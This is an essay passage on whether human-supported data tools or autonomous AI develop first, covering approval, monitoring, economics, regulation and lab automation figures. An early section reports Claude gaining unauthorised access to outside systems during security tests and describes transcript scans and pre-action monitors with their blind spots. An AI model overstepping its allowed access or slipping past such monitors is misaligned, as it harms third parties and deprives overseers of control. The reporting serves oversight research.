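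The statistics project is a harder case because a request to a public dashboard's server looks much like any other request for data, and the approver would have had to ask where the token came from. The researcher had set the task, but that didn't prevent the shortcut. At the university, the early steps were requests for files. An approver with some knowledge of security might have become suspicious at the second or third request, and should have refused the final command. Someone without that knowledge might have approved every step, because each was a reasonable way to get the tool working.

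Human approval would have helped least in Anthropic's most serious cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake meant it was connected. An approver who believed the same thing would have thought the model was attacking a practice target as planned, and let it continue. Catching the error would have required information the model lacked, such as a live record of the test's connections to the outside world.

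Checking afterwards also has limits. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of such tests but missed a set that included the fourth incident, which dated from January and came to light in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first filter picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Reading those at one minute each would take a person nearly 80 years of full-time work. Anthropic had Claude read them, and it found no other cases as serious.

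Anthropic has since moved some of the checking to before the action, without requiring a person to approve everything. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that checks for attempts to break out of a test and for unexpected internet access. When the program finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the handover rules in medical screening, the program can miss cases without anyone noticing. A filter for unexpected internet access would also have missed the police tip, because that model was supposed to be online.

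Anthropic built further tools for the October cases, and in tests they blocked every one of those cases. That is a minimum requirement, since the company already knew what to look for. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

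## Which route develops first

In debates about data tools and autonomous systems, the one that develops "first" can mean the first that engineers are able to build, the first to be widely used, or the first to outperform the best people working without help. The answer can differ across these meanings, even for a single task.

### Possible, common, or better than anyone unaided

For most tasks, a data tool becomes possible first because it only has to sense, filter and display information. A map program has to find the route, while a self-driving car also has to drive it. The exceptions are tasks where acting is simpler than explaining the situation to a person. In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that swung outwards and narrowed the steam valve when the engine ran too fast. If a worker had controlled the valve instead, the engine would also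 have needed a dial, and the worker would have reacted more slowly than the governor.

Which kind of system is more common depends on whether one counts all decisions equally or gives more weight to important ones. A spam filter may discard a hundred messages in a day while its user reads twenty and thinks hard about one. The filter makes far more decisions than its user, who still makes the one that matters most to her.

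People using AI should outperform the best unaided people no later than AI alone does, because once an AI can do so, anyone can match it by copying its answers. They may get there earlier if a weaker AI adds something they lack. In practice, AI alone can still get there first, either because people have no time to copy its answers, as in emergency braking, or because they reject good advice, as many of the doctors with GPT-4 seem to have done.

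### Forecasts from 1960 to 2014

Licklider expected machines to outdo the human brain at most things eventually, but only after a fairly long period of partnership. He cited a study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military importance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. For most intellectual work, he was right that partnership would come first. It has lasted about four times as long as his central guess, though his range was wide enough to fit almost any outcome.

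In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a reason to expect tools that support people to develop before fully autonomous systems. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building AI from nothing, because in people "the hardest development problems have already been solved". For example, software that helps a nurse keep track of 66 measurements for each of 30 patients can rely on her sight, speech and common sense, which an engineer would have to reproduce to replace her.

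The argument that tools supporting people would develop first held up well for decades. Spreadsheets and search engines were useful long before any program could hold a conversation. Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, five years before Kasparov tried it, and such teams stayed ahead of programs alone for perhaps ten years.

However, Vinge's argument concerns the starting point, not the speed of improvement. The person in the partnership stays about as capable as before, so nearly all further progress comes from the machine, which can keep those gains when it works alone. Developers also gave autonomous systems Vinge's head start by building on existing intelligence without keeping a person involved. They trained neural networks on text that people had written, and so copied many abilities that nobody knew how to program.

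Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. One measure of progress towards it is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found that this length doubles about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

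With four years left in Vinge's period, whole jobs are still harder for AI models than single tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the regular work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the context themselves, and the institute judged them as it would judge a person. The best two scored 65% on average in October. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models met the standard for an employee in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI.

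Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, predicted in *Zero to One* (2014) that the most valuable companies of the coming decades would use computers to empower people instead of replacing them. He based this on PayPal's experience around 2000, when it was losing more than $10 million a month to card fraud. Its engineers wrote software to cancel suspicious payments automatically, but thieves changed their methods within hours. PayPal then succeeded by having the software flag the most suspicious payments for people to judge.

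Thiel argued that people gain so much from working with computers because the two are good at different things. People make plans and judge complicated situations, while computers process large amounts of data. For example, he noted that one of the world's largest computers had learned to recognise cats with 75% accuracy, which a four-year-old does perfectly. That gap in image recognition closed within a few years. Palantir has grown into a very large company by selling tools to analysts, so his prediction was right about his own business. But it depended on the differences between people and computers staying large, and he gave little reason to think they would.

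### Tools outside the body and changes to the brain

Other forecasts compared AI with making people more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that AI would be easier because brains didn't evolve to be modified. He compared enhancing a brain to enlarging a living bird, step by step, until it was the size of a Boeing 747 and could fly as fast, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable. He argued that building a 747 from scratch is also hard, but easier than enlarging the bird.

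In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also thought AI was the most likely route to an intellect far beyond any human's. He estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos by genetic prediction might raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points, but the children would need some twenty years to grow up. He doubted that healthy people would want brain implants, because surgery is risky and a screen provides most of the same benefits. The eye already takes in far more information than a person can use, so a faster connection to the brain would not remove that limit.

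Events so far support both forecasts. Brain implants mainly help people who can't move or speak, and nobody has shown a large increase in a healthy adult's intelligence, while AI has improved enormously. But neither forecast counts against data tools. Bostrom's point about the screen is a reason to prefer them to implants, and Yudkowsky's bird analogy applies to changing the brain, which data tools don't do.

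Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, surveyed methods in 2024 that might produce many people who think much better than today's best thinkers. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* covers gene editing, brain implants, added brain tissue, copying a brain into a computer, and supports outside the brain such as better tools. He compares them using rough numbers that he says are made up. He is most hopeful about changing the genomes of future children and expects much less from outside supports.

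His ranking follows partly from his goal. A tool that saves a billion people an hour a week could be very valuable but would do little to advance that goal. Tools also work for adults who are alive now, and users can stop using them if they don't help. If powerful autonomous AI is only years away, a method that takes a generation can't come first, however strong its effect.

### The price of a person's attention

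Companies choose between tools and autonomous systems largely on cost. Suppose an AI drafts replies to customers for five cents each, and an employee paid $30 an hour takes two minutes to check one. Checking costs a dollar, 20 times as much as the draft. If one draft in 100 contains a mistake that would cost the company $50, and the employee catches them all, each check saves 50 cents on average, which is less than it costs. If a mistake would cost $500, each check saves $5 on average and is worth paying for.

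Suppose a better model makes a mistake in one draft out of 1,000. Even if each mistake costs $500, checking a draft saves only 50 cents on average, while the employee costs as much as before. Better AI therefore weakens the business case for human approval, even if the approver catches every mistake.

Taxes can add to this pressure. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labour at 25.5 to 33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5%. A company can therefore save money by automating a task even when a person could do it for the same pre-tax cost.

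### Training data that people leave behind

People who use a data tool also produce records of how to do the work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose software had learned to suggest replies from earlier conversations, including those of the best workers. The suggestions increased the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least experienced workers gained much more than that, while the most experienced gained little.

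This is a good result for a data tool, but it also shows how a tool can lead to an autonomous system. Each time a worker accepts a suggestion, edits it or writes her own, she labels an example of a good reply. After a few million examples, the company can identify the kinds of question for which the software's first suggestion rarely needed changes, and let the software answer those by itself. By then the software has acquired some of the workers' private knowledge, which raises the information overlap between the workers and the software.

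Autonomous systems don't always need records of human decisions. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing only against itself, which was possible because the rules of chess determine who won. Human records matter most for tasks with no such clear measure of success, such as calming an angry customer. For those tasks, a period in which people use data tools may be necessary before autonomous systems can develop.

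### Who gains from autonomy

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs compare AI that can work alone with AI that can only assist people. In their model, problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and someone with knowledge of 0.4 can solve the easiest 40%. She can ask a more knowledgeable helper about the rest, which takes some of the helper's time.

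Suppose an AI has knowledge of 0.8, computing power is plentiful, and helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting one. If the AI can only assist, its owners have no other use for it, so competition pushes its price towards zero. The worker can now solve 80% of problems and earns about 0.8 instead of 0.4.

If the AI can also work alone, she has to pay for its time, because a machine that isn't helping her could earn 0.8 by itself. She needs help with 60% of her problems, which takes 0.3 of a machine's time and costs 0.24. She therefore earns 0.56, which is still better than 0.4 but well below 0.8.

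The order is reversed for an expert with knowledge of 0.95, because she can supervise autonomous machines but has none to supervise if the AI can only assist. Autonomous machines get stuck on 20% of problems, and helping one takes a tenth of her time, so she can supervise ten. Together they solve 9.5 problems, and she keeps 1.5 after paying 8 for the machines, compared with 0.95 on her own.

Ide and Talamàs find the same pattern in general. The least knowledgeable people benefit most from assistive AI and the most knowledgeable from autonomous AI, and total output is higher with autonomy. Their model also suggests that the owners of computing power will push for autonomy because they have a great deal to gain from it. In the example, a computer allowed only to assist earns almost nothing, while one allowed to act earns 0.8.

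The model puts all knowledge on one scale, so an AI at 0.8 can do everything a person at 0.4 can, and the person contributes only time. A nurse may know something about a patient that no machine has recorded, and the scale can't represent that knowledge. The prediction about wages is most credible for work where such knowledge hardly matters.

### Different rules for advice and action

American law makes it easier to sell some medical software that only advises. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that meets four conditions doesn't count as a medical device, so it needs no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must work with medical information such as patients' records, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendation so that they needn't rely mainly on the software. It must also not analyse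 medical images or signals.

This boundary doesn't match the one between data tools and autonomous systems. A program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram is a device because it analyses an image, even if two radiologists make every decision. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also counted sepsis alarm software as a device, because it doubted that a doctor in a hurry could review enough to judge for herself.

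The FDA's 2022 guidance favoured lists of options over a single answer, on the theory that a list leaves more of the decision to the doctor. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this preference for cases where only one recommendation makes clinical sense. The preference had weak support, since radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice most often when they saw a list of five diagnoses.

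The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. The EU postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system for one of the sensitive uses can fall outside the high-risk category if it does only preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people.

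Such rules give companies a reason to keep a person in the process, but perhaps only on paper. Europe's data-protection law restricts significant decisions made entirely by machine. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. The court in effect looked at who determined the outcome. Applying that test widely would require evidence of how often people depart from the machine's advice, and few organisations publish it.

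### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index is one of the few regular measurements of whether people delegate tasks to AI or work on them with it. A classifier sorts conversations with Claude into five types. The index counts two as automation, in which the user gives an instruction and either takes the result or then asks for corrections. It counts the other three as augmentation, in which the user develops something with Claude over several turns, asks it to check their work, or asks it to explain something.

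Augmentation on the Claude website fell from 57% in January 2025 to 52% in November, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). It had risen to about 53% by February 2026, mainly because people asked for more checking and explaining, according to Anthropic (2026). By contrast, among businesses that connect Claude to their own software through its programming interface (API), automation made up 77% of use in the Anthropic report of September 2025 and about 75% that November.

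These labels don't mean what "augmentation" and "autonomous" mean in other research on people and machines. Someone who asks for a translation, reads it and decides whether to send it counts as automating, even though Claude takes no action without her approval. Someone who spends an hour revising an essay with Claude counts as augmented even if the essay gets worse. Business use can also be misleading, since one kind that at least doubled its share between November and February was financial software, some of which informs traders or proposes investments without placing trades.

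The API's automation share then dropped sharply in February, possibly because the mix of products had changed rather than because businesses had become more cautious. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had grown to a large part of the traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests that the index labels separately.

A later edition of the index, covering spring 2026, gives no new overall split but rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, someone writing a blog post typically went through 13 rounds with Claude in a chat but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code. The gap remained when the products ran the same model, so product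 design affects how much people delegate.

The share of projects on GitHub, where programmers keep their code, with coding agent activity more than doubled in the months after late 2025, according to Anthropic. People who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. An index based only on chats would miss most of this growth in agent use.

Experience seems to have the opposite effect in chats. People who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less and worked through more drafts with it than newer users did. Claude also rated their conversations as successful more often, by about four percentage points after adjustment for the task and other differences. They may have learned that working together gets better results, or those who kept using Claude may have been better at it from the start.

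So far, people have stayed involved in highly paid kinds of work. Claude produced more text per turn there than in low-paid kinds, but people also took about 1.5 times as many turns.

### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have gone furthest in handing their own work to AI, and two of them now publish measurements. Each number counts something different:

| Measurement | Earlier | Later | What it counts |
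| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Work in which Claude made the main decisions, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| Claude's choice of the next research step | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Difficult points where Claude's judgement matched a researcher's |
| OpenAI tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | Tasks researchers gave to agents that needed no human help |
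| OpenAI tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | The same, for longer tasks |

The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. People still supervised the work that Claude "led". Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the change from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as where to take the research. Whether AI led a piece of work is a matter of judgement, and a model that judges related models' work may be too generous or too strict. The rise from under 1% is too large for modest errors to erase, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

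Outsiders can check only part of this. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

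EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents. The success rate would therefore rise if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, even if the agents stayed the same, and it would understate the agents' improvement if growing trust led researchers to hand over harder tasks. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a run and reporting problems is close to what a data tool does, so OpenAI's agents seem most dependable at work that data tools already do.

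OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) adds that the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends a night on a useless experiment raises it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead described it as three days of research output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to release a system.

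The researchers clearly value the agents. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so low price can't be the main reason they use them.

AI research in late 2026 therefore looks like a partnership in which agents do more and more steps without approval while people keep control of the direction. Anthropic considers the continuation of this trend one of three possible futures. The Decoder reports that a company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. At the higher figure, each person would direct the equivalent of 1,000 workers. If she spent an eight-hour day only on checking, she would have 29 seconds for each worker's daily output, so she could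 choose the goals but could hardly know how the work was done.

### Whether anyone can choose the order

Bostrom has argued since 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. Under this approach, people would develop tools for judgement and forecasting before highly autonomous AI, as Forethought proposes. The case for trying is that the order already depends on human decisions. Legislatures and companies can change tax rates, device rules and default product settings, all of which affect how much people delegate.

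In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules a few days earlier. Anthropic suggests that an agreement could rely on computing power, which outsiders can verify more easily than most other parts of AI research. But a general slowdown would delay better tools as well as better agents, so it would favour tools only if people used the extra time to build and adopt them.

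One objection is that the two routes share most of their technology. A model that can explain a contract to a lawyer can also negotiate one, and the same training improves both abilities. A government can fund better forecasting tools, but it can't easily fund a language model that gives good advice but can't act well on its own. Bengio's Scientist AI is an unfinished attempt to build something like that.

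Better tools also speed up AI research. Programmers were among the first to benefit from AI that suggests code, and some of them used it to build the agents that now write most of the code. Developing tools first might therefore shorten the time before autonomous systems overtake them.

Competition also makes restraint difficult. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that a small group can speed up a technology by itself, but slowing one down requires most of the people working on it to agree, and stopping it requires all of them. Even within one company, restrictions on one model can shift work to others. In August 2026, OpenAI limited where staff could run its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. The computing power used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

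These objections apply mainly to research, and the order is easier to influence where people use AI. A hospital can require a doctor's approval however capable the software is, and a regulator can require it of every hospital, so that none loses patients to a cheaper rival. One drawback is that total output in Ide and Talamàs's model is lower when AI may only assist. Such a rule also becomes harder to defend if unsupervised AI makes fewer mistakes than supervised AI, because the rule would then harm patients. A legislature could set an accuracy standard in advance and lift the requirement for each task when a system meets it, but someone would have to keep testing how well doctors and software perform separately and together.
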